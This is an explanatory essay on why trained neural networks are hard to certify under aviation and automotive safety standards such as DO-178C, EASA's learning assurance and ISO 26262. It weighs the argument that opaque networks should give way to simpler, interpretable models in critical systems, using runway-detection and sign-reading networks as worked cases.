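# Why deep neural networks are hard to certify for safety, and the case for simpler models in critical systems

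## The argument and its terms

Aircraft, road vehicles, medical devices and industrial plants depend on software whose failure can kill people, and makers generally have to show that this software is safe enough before it can be used. Deep neural networks, which are behind most recent progress in artificial intelligence, have proved hard to approve on those terms. Some engineers and researchers argue that this is because nobody can read how a network gets from its inputs to its outputs, and that critical systems should therefore use simpler models that people can read.

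Britain's Civil Aviation Authority's *CS 26.200 Landing gear aural warning* requires a large aeroplane to sound a continuous warning whenever its flaps extend beyond a stated approach position while the landing gear is not fully extended and locked. The rule has two conditions, each either true or false, so an assessor can write out all four combinations, confirm that exactly one sets off the warning, and move on to checking the sensors and wiring.

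The other piece is a network that finds runways in camera images. Fritsch, Rügamer and Klushyn (2026) describe one they built at Airbus and LMU Munich in *Keyline Detection with YOLO*. It marks the four corners and five lines of each runway in view, which a later stage can use to work out where the aircraft is. They trained it on 6,730 images from 230 approaches to 95 airports. Each image is 1024 by 1024 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,145,728 values in total. If each value has 256 levels, the number of possible images is about 7.6 million digits long, compared with four cases for the landing gear. Nobody wrote down what a runway corner looks like. The network's behaviour lies in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and Rudner and Toner (2021) write in *Key Concepts in AI Safety* that modern networks have "millions (or even billions)" of them. An assessor could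 inspect every parameter and still not know whether the network will find the runway at the next airport.

### How a deep network computes

The building block of a network is a small calculation, the unit. It multiplies each of its inputs by a number of its own (a weight), adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice of function replaces negative sums with zero and leaves the rest alone, so that the output is

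y = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b).

A single unit can implement the landing-gear rule. The input x₁ is 1 when the flaps are past the limit, and x₂ is 1 when the gear is not locked; otherwise each is 0. With both weights set to 1 and the bias set to −1, the output is 1 when both conditions hold and 0 in the other three cases. This is easy to check because each input stands for a specific condition and there is only one step.

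A deep network arranges many units in layers and feeds the outputs of each layer into the next. In an image network, the first layer works on the pixels, and every later layer works on the outputs of units to which no engineer has assigned a meaning. Image networks mostly use convolutional layers, which apply the same small grids of weights at every position in the picture. A single layer that uses 3 × 3 grids to turn 64 input maps into 128 output maps has 3 × 3 × 64 × 128 = 73,728 weights, and an image network stacks dozens of layers.

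Rudner and Toner remark that the usual name "black box" is not quite right, because researchers fully understand the mathematical operations and can look up every parameter. But they cannot say how those values connect to the concepts people care about, so they cannot explain, for example, why a model mistook a cat for a dog.

The weights come from training. Aravantinos and Diehl (2018), in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, list what engineers supply: a dataset of inputs with the correct answer attached to each; an architecture, meaning the arrangement of the layers; and a loss function, which gives a positive number for how wrong an output is. Training starts from arbitrary weights, computes the loss on some examples, works out by calculus how the loss would change with each weight, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

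new w = w − η × (∂L/∂w),

where L is the loss and η the step size. Take a model with a single weight, whose output is w times its input. With w = 2 and an input of 3 it gives 6. If the correct answer is 9 and the loss is the squared error, the loss is 9 and its slope with respect to w is 2 × (6 − 9) × 3 = −18. A step size of 0.01 moves w to 2.18, the output to 6.54 and the loss to about 6.05. Real training makes the same kind of move for all the weights at once, many thousands of times over.

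Engineers then measure the network on validation data, change the architecture or the training settings, and train again until the results satisfy them. They keep a separate test set for the final measurement. Fritsch and colleagues, for example, tested on 683 images from ten airports that are not in the training data. The weights normally stay fixed after training, so the same image gives the same output each time. Aravantinos and Diehl describe the finished network as a product of trial and error that a reader typically cannot understand without the history of changes that led to it. They add that nobody should expect such a network to pass every test, because the tasks people give networks do not allow perfection.

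### Terms

A *safety-critical function* is one whose failure can kill, injure or cause serious damage. *Certification* is an authority's formal finding that a product meets the safety requirements that apply to it. A component's *assurance level* determines how rigorous the evidence for it must be, and rises with the harm that a failure would do. In aviation the levels run from A, where failure is catastrophic, down to E, where it has no effect. The level depends on the use as much as on the software. A network that finds the runway might need little evidence if it only draws an outline on a display for a pilot who can already see the runway, but could need the most if it steers an automatic landing with no other source of position. Aravantinos and Diehl wrote in 2018 that practitioners could not use machine learning at level A, or at the equivalent level for cars, and the dispute is mainly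 about these highest levels.

The *operating domain* is the set of conditions in which a system is designed and approved to work. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026), a public collection of about 110,000 simulated approach images, defines one for runway detection. The aircraft is between 6,000 and 280 metres short of the landing threshold, no more than 3 degrees to either side, on a descent path of between 1.8 and 5.2 degrees. It may bank by up to 30 degrees at the far end and up to 10 degrees near the runway. The weather is good, and the runway has the striped threshold marking that pilots call the piano. Evidence about the network applies only to these conditions, so it does not cover fog or an unmarked runway.

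A *specification* is a statement of required behaviour precise enough to check a system against. Somebody has to write one even for the landing gear. *§ 25.729 Retracting mechanism*, in the eCFR (the online edition of the US federal regulations), requires a warning when a crew attempts to land with the gear not locked down, but leaves the designer to decide which instrument readings count as an attempt. The British text defines an attempt by flap position.

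A model is *opaque* if a qualified person cannot follow how its inputs lead to its outputs. Opacity differs from secrecy, but *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) calls a model a "black box" if it is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary. The company Daedalean has published research on runway detection with the American and European aviation authorities but, according to *LARD* (2023), has disclosed neither its networks nor its training data. An authority can end secrecy by demanding the files, but having them would not remove opacity.

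An *interpretable model* is one whose form is constrained so that people can follow its computation without a second model to explain it. Rudner and Toner give the example of a model that predicts salary from age and years of schooling, with one weight for each factor that shows how much it counts. Rudin argues that no single definition works for every field. For data in tables, the useful constraint is often sparsity, which means using very few variables. In other cases, it may be a requirement that the output only rises as a certain input rises. Rudin describes a spectrum from models in which a person can see how all the variables jointly affect the output to models whose form is only lightly constrained.

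### The argument, premise by premise

In its full form the argument runs as follows.

1. Certifying a safety-critical function needs strong evidence that it behaves as intended across its operating domain.
2. For ordinary software, much of this evidence comes from reviewing the design, and nobody can review a trained network's design in that way.
3. Testing, formal proof and post-hoc explanation do not fill the gap at the highest assurance levels.
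4. People can review simpler models and prove things about them.
5. Simpler models perform well enough.
6. Critical functions should therefore use simpler models.

In the third premise, formal proof, or *formal verification*, means a mathematical proof that a model satisfies a stated property for every input in a given set. A *post-hoc explanation*, such as a map of the pixels that most affected the output, is an account of a model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training.

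The case against networks can hold even when the case for simpler models does not. A regulator might accept that no available evidence is enough to certify a network that lands an aircraft, and also find that no readable model can pick out a runway in a photograph. The argument would then be a reason to leave the task to the pilot or to radio equipment on the ground, not to install a simpler model. "Well enough" in the fifth premise is also ambiguous. It could mean "as well as the best network", in which case a small loss of accuracy refutes the premise, or "well enough for the function's own requirements", in which case a less accurate model can still qualify.

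### Two traditions

Safety engineers have written about the problem since the 1990s, often at the University of York. Morgan and Austin (1995), in *Safety critical neural networks*, complained that there were no trusted techniques for using networks in safety-critical systems and no unambiguous way to specify a network. They also found it hard to divide a network into useful parts, as engineers normally do to manage a complex design. A year later Morgan, Bedford, Morgan and Austin drew up requirements for a standard for certifying networks in such applications. Paven (1996), in *Validation and Verification of Embedded Neural Systems*, a thesis at Aston University, said there was no established method because existing ones were developed for conventional software and took no account of how networks differ from it.

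*Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* (Kurd and Kelly, 2003) is the clearest statement of this tradition. Kurd and Kelly started from the safety case, a document in which a developer uses objective evidence to argue that a system is acceptably safe. They wrote that for highly critical uses, this document needs arguments based on analysis as well as tests, but work on neural networks had produced almost only tests. Networks are harder to analyse than ordinary programs because a typical network's function is distributed across its weights. As a result, industry had limited networks to advisory roles in safety-related fields. Kurd and Kelly proposed four criteria for using them beyond those roles: the network computes the intended function, or a safe part of it; its behaviour is predictable and repeatable, even as it continues to learn; it tolerates faulty inputs; and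 it produces no hazardous outputs.

One approach was to keep neural networks but constrain them enough to make analysis possible, though its proponents warned that too much constraint would reduce performance. Kurd and Kelly (2007) proposed such a network in *Using fuzzy self-organising maps for safety critical systems*, one whose behaviour people can describe in meaningful expressions. Hessami and Sutherland (2019), in *Potential Methods to Enhance Safety within Neural Network Based Systems*, reported that the field still considered it impossible to prove systems with networks acceptably safe in uses such as autonomous vehicles, partly because nobody could show how a network reaches a given conclusion.

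The other tradition comes from statistics and machine learning. Its best-known advocate is Cynthia Rudin of Duke University, who published a paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019. Her examples are parole, bail, medical risk and failures of the electrical grid. Most of them are decisions about people, made from tabular data, and not functions that an aviation authority would certify. She argues that explanations of black boxes are often unreliable, and that the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is largely a myth in this kind of work. She recommends building an interpretable model from the start, which goes further than Kurd and Kelly, who would have kept the network and changed its structure. The fourth and fifth premises draw most on her side of the literature, and the first two on the work of the safety engineers. Rudner and Toner, writing for a policy institute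 at Georgetown University, applied her advice to safety-critical settings, suggesting that until someone finds a way to interpret deep networks, the best option may be to use simpler models whenever possible.

### The main replies

One reply is that evidence about how engineers built a network can substitute for reading the network itself. EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, has worked with Daedalean on a development process adapted to machine learning, and its guidance now calls for *learning assurance*, planned evidence that engineers have found and corrected the errors in training a model. Another reply is that engineers can prove properties of some networks. *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2023) uses the geometry of the camera to design a runway network with certifiable bounds on its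 error. Opacity may also be partial, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) breaks a landing network's internal values into interpretable components to show that its predictions rely largely on the content of the image and little on its style. Some would blame the missing specification more than the opacity, and Morgan and Austin themselves found it "tempting to believe" that, given a rigid specification, proof would be easier for a network than for ordinary software. Simpler models may also not perform well enough, since Aravantinos and Diehl observe that engineers turn to networks precisely where they have failed to break a task into steps they could program by hand, above all in computer vision. A network may not need the highest level of assurance if a *runtime guard*, a separate and simpler component, checks each output during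 operation and switches to a safe alternative when a check fails.

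## What certification asks for and where a trained network falls short

Aviation has unusually detailed rules about evidence for critical software, so it is a good place to check whether approval depends on someone reading the design. The central document is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011 and its European counterpart EUROCAE issued as ED-12C. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and its European counterpart, EASA, both accept it as a way to show that airborne software meets their regulations.

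DO-178C consists largely of objectives that a developer must meet, with more objectives at higher assurance levels. The failure categories in the table below come from *DesCert* (2022), a report on designing software for certification, and the other figures come from *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025).

| Level | Effect of a failure | Objectives | Code coverage that tests must reach |
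|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Modified condition/decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | None |
| E | No effect | None | None |

The big step is between levels D and C. At level D, an assessor judges the software mostly by its requirements and test results. From level C upwards, the assessor also examines the detailed design and the code.

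### From requirement to test

For the landing-gear warning, the system requirement is the British rule. Engineers turn this into high-level requirements for the software. For example, the software might have to switch the warning on when the measured flap angle exceeds a certain number and any gear-lock signal is off. Low-level requirements add whatever a programmer needs to write the code without making further decisions, such as the units of each signal and how often to read it. The programmer writes source code, and a compiler turns it into the object code that runs on the aircraft. Testers derive tests from the requirements and run them on the object code.

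Developers must also record how these items connect. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, stress that the links must run in both directions, whatever development method a company uses. Developers can then follow the links down to check that every requirement has code and a test, and up to check that every line of code has a reason to be there.

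Sometimes a programmer adds behavior for a reason that isn't in any higher requirement, such as making the software ignore gear signals shorter than a tenth of a second so that a loose contact doesn't set off the warning. DO-178C calls this a derived requirement, and developers must report it to the people who assess the safety of the whole system, since they may know of a case in which a tenth of a second matters.

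### Where the links break

Engineers can still produce the top and bottom of this chain when the software contains a network. They can write a requirement that the system must find runways in good weather from six kilometres out. The code that multiplies inputs by weights is short enough for a reviewer to check line by line.

Dmitriev and colleagues treat the trained network itself as the low-level requirements, because its arithmetic specifies exactly what to code. (DO-331, a supplement to DO-178C for model-based development, contains a similar arrangement.) The code then traces easily to the network, but the network does not trace to the high-level requirements. Nobody can identify which weights are there because a runway may be wet, or which serve no stated purpose. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi (Leonardo), Fabre (Airbus Helicopters)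 and Cofer (Collins Aerospace), attributes this to the fact that a learned system's intended behaviour emerges from training and not from "shall" statements.

Derived requirements are hidden for the same reason. If most of the training runways had grass beside them, the network may have come to rely on grass. That reliance would be a derived requirement that no engineer chose and that the safety assessors would never know about.

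DO-178C has rules for tables of numbers that change what a program does without changing its code, and a network's weights look like such a table. But the developer must verify all the behaviour the table produces. According to Dmitriev and colleagues, this is practical for a small set of parameters but impossible for a large network that nobody can interpret.

A neural network can still be approved at level D, which has no objectives for low-level requirements or source code. Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that developers can meet all of the level's objectives with standard methods, provided that the network stops learning before it enters service. The premise that approval depends on reviewing the design therefore holds only at level C and above.

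### Coverage

Tests can show that software meets its requirements, but not that it does nothing else. DO-178C therefore requires developers to measure how much of the code their requirements-based tests run. Code that these tests never run may do something nobody asked for, or it may mean that a test or a requirement is missing.

The levels differ in how thoroughly tests must exercise the code. Suppose the program sounds the warning if "flaps past limit AND gear not locked" is true. Level C requires *statement coverage*, which means every statement must run at least once. One test with both conditions true achieves this. Level B requires *decision coverage*, which means the combined condition must be true in one test and false in another. A test with both conditions true and a test with both false are enough. Now suppose the programmer typed OR instead of AND. The warning still sounds in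 the first test and stays silent in the second, so the program passes both tests despite the mistake.

Level A requires *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC). For each condition, the tests must show that changing it alone changes the result. With two conditions joined by AND, this takes three tests.

| Test | Flaps past limit | Gear not locked | Correct result | Result if the programmer typed OR |
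|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Warning | Warning |
| 2 | No | Yes | Silence | Warning |
| 3 | Yes | No | Silence | Warning |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the flaps, and tests 1 and 3 only in the gear. Code that mistakenly uses OR fails two of the three. A decision with n independent conditions needs at least n + 1 such tests, so ten conditions need at least 11, while trying every combination would take 1,024.

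A network's code has hardly any decisions for tests to cover. It multiplies, adds and replaces negative sums with zero in the same order whatever the picture shows. Almost any picture produces both positive and negative sums, so it tests both outcomes of the replacement step. Dmitriev and colleagues cite a result from *DeepXplore*, a 2017 paper by Pei and others, in which "a single randomly picked test input" reached 100% code coverage. An untrained network would reach the same coverage.

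Such a score can miss a mistake in the single unit that implements the gear warning, y = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1). Suppose training had left the bias at 0 instead of −1, and that any output above zero sounds the warning. The unit would then warn when either condition holds, which is the OR mistake again. A test with both conditions true and a test with both false would run all of the code, and the unit would pass both. MC/DC would not require a third test, because the code contains no AND. Coverage measures apply only to code, so they don't check the value of the bias.

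*DeepXplore* proposed counting units instead. Its *neuron coverage* is the share of units whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test, so a set of tests that leaves many units below the threshold counts as incomplete. *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun et al., 2019) adapted MC/DC itself, looking for pairs of inputs in which a change in one unit alone changes a unit in the next layer.

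But the result is hard to act on. If the tests miss a line of code, an engineer can read the line and work out what is missing. A unit that stays inactive has no stated purpose, so the engineer cannot tell which test to add or whether the gap matters. There is also experimental evidence against the measure. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) found that tests generated to raise neuron coverage detected fewer defects, used less natural inputs and pushed the network towards a narrower range of answers.

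### Learning assurance and the W

EASA addresses these gaps with learning assurance, the planned evidence about errors in training. Under the full definition, which Bezzecchi and colleagues quote, the finished component must also meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise, and be robust. Generalising means working on inputs that were not in the training data, and being robust means that small disturbances to the input do not stop it working correctly.

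Engineers usually draw the development of a safety-critical system as a V. The left arm goes down from the requirements for the whole system to the code, and the right arm goes up from tests of small parts to tests of the whole, with each kind of test checking the design step opposite it. Daedalean proposed adding a second V for the learning process, which turns the V into a W. EASA built its first guidance on machine learning, in 2021, around this W-shaped process.

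The added V for the runway network would go roughly like this. Engineers write requirements for the images as well as for the network, such as how many approaches at dusk the collection must contain. They collect the images, label them and check the labels, then train and test the network in the usual way. EASA also expects a numerical bound on how well the network generalises. Programmers then convert the network for the aircraft's computer, which is less powerful than the machines used for training, and show that the network performs no worse after the conversion. Conventional integration and testing follow.

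A trained network allows a different form of traceability. An auditor can start from the network on the aircraft, find the training run that produced it and the images used in that run, and trace those images back to a requirement about dusk. But the auditor cannot go from the requirement to the weights that satisfy it. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA's guidance allows for this, expecting additional safety measures to reduce the remaining risk where full insight into a model's internal logic is out of reach. They also list choosing a more interpretable architecture as one way to meet EASA's demand for explainability. A developer may therefore use a simpler model to satisfy EASA, but does not have to.

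The FAA is less convinced that evidence about the process is enough. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it is concerned that the industry's draft standard for machine learning focuses on how developers build a model and says too little about evaluating the finished product. The FAA has told companies to expect requirements on measurable properties of the trained model, including its expected error, the statistical confidence behind that figure, how much the output changes when the input changes slightly, and whether the data cover the whole range of valid inputs. By their summary, the FAA's 2024 roadmap will also require applicants to show that the system's decisions trace to requirements and that people can understand or oversee them. A system could meet the last requirement without being understandable, because a pilot can oversee a system without understanding how it works.

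### The limits regulators have set

Neither learning assurance nor the FAA's measurements have made networks acceptable at the highest levels. EASA says it will initially accept only applications in which no machine-learning component is at level A or B, and only components trained before they enter service, by supervised learning (from examples with correct answers attached). Even if the network is a small part of a larger system, the developer must treat it with the full rigour of the level assigned to it.

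EUROCAE and the engineering association SAE International are jointly writing the industry's draft, titled ED-324 at EUROCAE and ARP6983 at SAE. SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, describes a first edition that also stops at level C and covers only supervised models that do not adapt in service. Developers cannot use it for a function that the hazard analysis places at a higher level. A later edition is to cover more techniques, such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that the group writing the draft, which includes the regulators, has not agreed on even initial guidance for levels A and B. *DEM* (2024), a paper on certifying the individual outputs of a network, reviewed earlier research and found discussion of approval at levels D and C, but no network that had reached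 level A.

These ceilings support the claim that today's evidence is not enough for the most critical functions, but they are weaker support for the claim that opacity is the reason. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute EASA's exclusion to limited operating experience and the lack of accepted assurance techniques, and say that EASA will revisit it as the techniques improve. In the second issue of its concept paper, guidance published in 2024 ahead of formal rules, EASA lists "limits to human comprehension" of a model's behaviour as one of several challenges, along with data quality and unintended behaviour.

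The ceilings apply to machine learning in general, including models that people can read. A small decision tree trained on flight data is a supervised model, so a developer who took it through the new process would also have to stop at level C. The developer could perhaps avoid this limit by copying the tree's rules into ordinary low-level requirements and certifying the result as conventional software, which nobody could do with a runway network. But the developer would still have to justify each rule by something other than its fit to the data.

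ED-324 was still unpublished in October 2026. The joint group was formed in 2019, and its first ballot at SAE drew about 1,800 comments. The target for publication was June 2026 in the presentation and the third quarter of 2026 in EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page for its half of the group, now lists the standard as a draft due by 31 December 2026.

EASA's formal rules are not finished either. In November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which contains general specifications for trustworthy AI and refers to the unfinished ED-324. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation. EASA (2026) also released a third issue of its concept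 paper, open for comment until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent.

The first approval has been expected for some time. EASA sorts AI applications into three levels by how much the human does. These are separate from the assurance levels, and Level 1 covers systems that only assist a person. Dubois (2024), in *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*, reported that EASA's framework would make a Level 1 approval possible in 2025. Bezzecchi and colleagues then expected the first formal approvals by the end of that year. According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, EASA's AI programme manager said a traffic-detection system might be certified early in 2026. AVweb's account of EASA's AI conference that September mentions no approval. In the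 United States, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a project that ended in September 2024, describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

### Two worked attempts

Collins Aerospace, an avionics maker, brought the FAA the easiest case it could find, a function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The pilot is free to ignore the recommendation, so the function belongs at level D. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, explain that the function uses a compact network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computing. The company gave the FAA test results and descriptions of the network, its intended operating conditions, and its training data and procedure. The two sides agreed on what would count as compliance and recorded it in an approved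 issue paper, a document the FAA uses to settle new questions case by case.

The issue paper is an agreement on a method and does not certify a product. The network's task is also unusually easy to check, because an older algorithm already does it. Engineers can run that algorithm on the ground for any flight and compare the two outputs, which nobody can do for a network that detects runways in photographs.

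Collins concludes from the exercise that engineers verify a feature "by its behavior and its effect on system safety, not by its implementation choice", according to Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*. This view fits level D well but conflicts with the current DO-178C from level C upwards, because most of the objectives added there are about the implementation.

In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) attempted level C with a system that reads airport signs through a camera at the front of the aircraft. The system is at level D if it only displays signs to the pilot, level C if it warns the crew or brakes when the aircraft is about to cross a holding line without permission, and level B or A if it steers an aircraft that taxis by itself. They had already worked through the level D version and now built the level C one.

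The system uses two networks instead of one. They have different structures, with 19 and 50 layers, and different people built them in different programming languages. One was trained on images from the flight simulator FlightGear and the other on images from X-Plane. A simple monitor compares their answers and blocks the output if they identify different signs or place the sign in different parts of the picture. Aviation's rules for redundant designs then allow each network to be at level D while the whole system meets level C.

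To link the data to the requirements, the team tagged every image with the conditions it satisfies. Of the 552 images in the set they show, 96 are linked to a requirement for foggy weather and 48 to one for snow. An assessor can easily see that few images cover snow, but not how the networks processed them.

The team analysed 23 objectives. They met 14 directly and covered four by testing the networks themselves instead of the final code on the aircraft's computer. The other five would require somebody to read the network, so the team relied on the double design, using a second network and a monitor to compensate. These five include tracing the networks to the high-level requirements, identifying derived requirements, and test coverage, for which they found no meaningful measure.

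Whether they do so depends on the two networks rarely making the same mistake, because the monitor passes any answer both networks agree on. Using different simulators and programmers makes shared mistakes less likely, but both networks still learned from simulated signs. The monitor is also lenient. It accepts two boxes around a sign if their overlap is at least 0.32 of the total area they cover. Two boxes of equal size would meet this threshold if a little under half of each overlapped. The team chose the threshold so that the system would give an answer more than 95% of the time, which is a target for availability and does not measure how often a wrong answer gets through. No authority has approved the system. Dmitriev and colleagues present their own analysis of compliance and leave the self-taxiing version for later.

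### A pull towards older methods

Some companies have reacted to the strict standards by changing their technology. In the second issue of its concept paper, EASA says that meeting aviation's high safety standards "pushes certain applicants towards a renewed set of knowledge-based AI approaches". These systems reason with rules and logic, which people can write down and review as they would other software. This is rare evidence from a regulator that the case for simpler models influences real projects, but it is a single remark with no names or numbers, and EASA says in the same sentence that learning remains predominant in the applications it receives. Systems built on hand-written rules also differ from the interpretable models that Rudin recommends, most of which still learn from data. The third issue includes symbolic AI, another name for knowledge-based methods, so companies taking this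 route should get guidance of their own.

### Cars and the AI Act

ISO 26262 is the car industry's main standard for the safety of electronics and software. It rates each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and whether the driver could control it, then assigns a level from A to D. Level D is the strictest, the reverse of aviation. The standard uses the same V-model and much the same coverage measures, and highly recommends MC/DC at level D, so a neural network is hard to certify under it for the same reasons.

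Carmakers have had a document on AI for longer. The International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, in December 2024. It adds a safety process for AI components and their data to ISO 26262, along lines similar to learning assurance. A PAS, or publicly available specification, needs less agreement than a full international standard. Unlike in aviation, carmakers in the United States certify for themselves that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, so they can sell a car that relies on a network for its vision without first persuading a regulator that the evidence for the network is enough. Networks are common in cars and almost absent from cockpits, but this difference is therefore weak evidence about whether anyone has solved the assurance problem.

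The European Union's AI Act sets general duties for high-risk AI systems, including risk management, data quality and human oversight. It requires enough transparency for users to interpret a system's output, but not a model whose workings people can read. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that these duties have been postponed to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The Act applies to aircraft and cars through each sector's own rules, and EASA wrote its 2025 proposal to bring the Act's high-risk requirements into aviation. A company that wants to put a network in a cockpit will therefore deal with the Act mainly through EASA's specifications, which are still in draft.

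## Is opacity the obstacle, or the missing specification?

EASA lists the limits of human comprehension as one of several challenges, so it is unclear how much of the difficulty would remain if people could understand a network. The answer depends partly on what they would need to understand, because writers use "opacity" for several different problems.

### Kinds of opacity

In a 2016 article, Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity. A company may keep its model secret, the people examining it may lack the technical skills to understand it, or it may be too complex for anyone to understand. The complexity arises because training adjusts a vast number of values together in a way that doesn't match how people reason. An authority can overcome the first two, so complexity is the one that remains for certification.

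In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel distinguishes three things an expert may not know about a complex program. Functional transparency means knowing which algorithm the program carries out. Structural transparency means knowing how the code carries it out, and run transparency means knowing what happened when a particular computer ran the code on particular data. Each can be missing while the others are present. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope and corrupt its data even if the algorithm and the code are faultless. The runway network lacks functional transparency because nobody can state the rule by which it turns pixels into runway corners, even though a reviewer can check its code.

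Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A network is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, an input leads to an output, and training-opaque if they cannot say how, in general, the training data led to its parameters. To find what causes each kind, Søgaard starts with a model that people consider readable, such as a small decision tree (nested if-else questions learned from data), and adds properties of deep networks one at a time.

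Non-linear steps do not make such a model opaque. Søgaard gives an example with two of them in sequence that anyone can follow: numbers up to 15 come out unchanged, numbers between 15 and 30 come out as 4x + 3, and larger numbers come out as 12x + 19. But nobody could follow a tree with millions of nested questions, so size alone is enough to make a model inference-opaque. Training opacity comes from learning in small batches, because the final weights can depend on the order in which the examples arrived. Learning assurance relies on records of the training run, which help with training opacity but not with inference opacity.

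### Three tests and six hard cases

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) questions the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. He offers three tests: whether a person can work through every calculation from the input and parameters in a reasonable time, whether each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, and whether the person understands the algorithm that trained the model.

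The table applies these tests to six cases. The linear model multiplies each of 5,000 features by a weight and adds up the results. Its features are "engineered", meaning people built them from the raw measurements, for instance as ratios or averages over time.

| Case | Can a person work through one output? | Do the parts make sense? | Does a person understand the training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree with 10,000 leaves | Yes, about 14 questions if the tree is balanced | Yes, if the inputs do | Yes |
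| Linear model with 5,000 engineered features | No, about 14 hours at ten seconds a feature | Doubtful | Yes |
| Lookup table with millions of entries | Yes, by finding one entry | Yes | Depends on how the entries arose |
| A million lines of ordinary code | Sometimes | Mostly | No training took place |
| Human pilot | No | No | Only the syllabus |
| Runway network | No | No | Only the rule for updating weights |

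The network fails the first test by a wide margin. On a grid of 256 by 256 positions, the layer with 73,728 weights described earlier would need about 4.8 billion multiplications for one image. A person doing one multiplication a second without a break would take about 153 years.

All six cases are inference-opaque by Søgaard's definition, since each is too large or complex for an expert to say in general how inputs lead to outputs. But the tree and the lookup table do well on Lipton's tests if the person only has to work through one output. Creel objects that this standard is too weak for calling a whole system transparent. A program might have a single path that anyone can trace, such as one that immediately produces an error message, while the rest is incomprehensible.

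Authorities can certify large conventional programs under DO-178C because reviewers divide the work and link each part of the code to a requirement. One person reading a million lines at one a minute would need about eight years of full-time work and could not keep all of it in mind, so size cannot be the whole reason networks are hard to certify. Lipton's second test, whether the parts make sense, is closest to the kind of understanding the standard requires. A network with twenty weights would pass the first test, since a person could do the arithmetic in minutes, but an assessor might still be unable to say which requirement a given weight serves.

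### A pedestrian detector that people can read

Suppose a carmaker had a pedestrian detector made of 50,000 readable rules, and it worked as well as the best network. Could an authority certify it?

Suppose an assessor reviewing a pedestrian detector finds a rule that raises the score when a dark patch is about three times as tall as it is wide. The assessor understands the rule but has nothing to check it against, because the requirement to detect pedestrians doesn't specify dark patches or their proportions. DO-178C would treat the rule as a derived requirement, one of thousands in the detector. The developer could justify these rules only by showing that they improve results on labelled images, which is the same evidence a developer would offer for a neural network.

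The obvious remedy, writing the missing specification, is difficult. "A person on foot" is clear to people, but it does not specify which patterns of pixels count as one. "An upright figure with two legs" excludes wheelchair users, crouching children and anyone standing behind a parked car, and it includes statues and posters. Engineers could add an exception for each of these, but they turned to learning because they had failed to write such a list.

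Labelled images partly replace the specification, since each gives the right answer for one input. But even millions of labels cover almost none of the possible images. Engineers can also set requirements for the whole detector, such as the maximum share of pedestrians it may miss at 50 metres. They would check this by measurement, and the result would be the same whether or not they could read the detector's rules.

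Mistakes in readable code can also go unnoticed until somebody has an independent answer to compare it with. Creel describes how scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, an astronomy project, ran the same model in two standard cosmology packages and got different results. Comparing them revealed coding errors that other users of the packages had not noticed. More generally, *Seeing without knowing*, an article on holding algorithms to account, questions whether opening a black box would ever be sufficient and lists ten limits of transparency as an ideal.

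Some networks have more complete specifications than others. Runway corners are fixed points on the ground, so engineers can calculate where each should appear in an image from the aircraft's position and the camera's geometry. The correct output is therefore exactly defined, even though nobody can define what a runway looks like in every light. Similarly, the altitude network from Collins can be checked against an older algorithm, and a collision-avoidance network that imitates a lookup table can be checked against that table. An exact reference gave Collins and the FAA something to agree on, though only for a compact network at level D, which suggests that opacity is not the only obstacle.

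A good argument on the other side is that people can recognise a wrong reason without being able to define the right one. *Certifiable AI* (Landgrebe, 2022) describes image networks that had learned to recognise horses by notes printed on the pictures. When researchers moved the notes to pictures of cars, the networks classified the cars as horses. Nobody needs a definition of a horse to see that this is wrong, and an ordinary test would miss the problem if its horse pictures carried the same notes.

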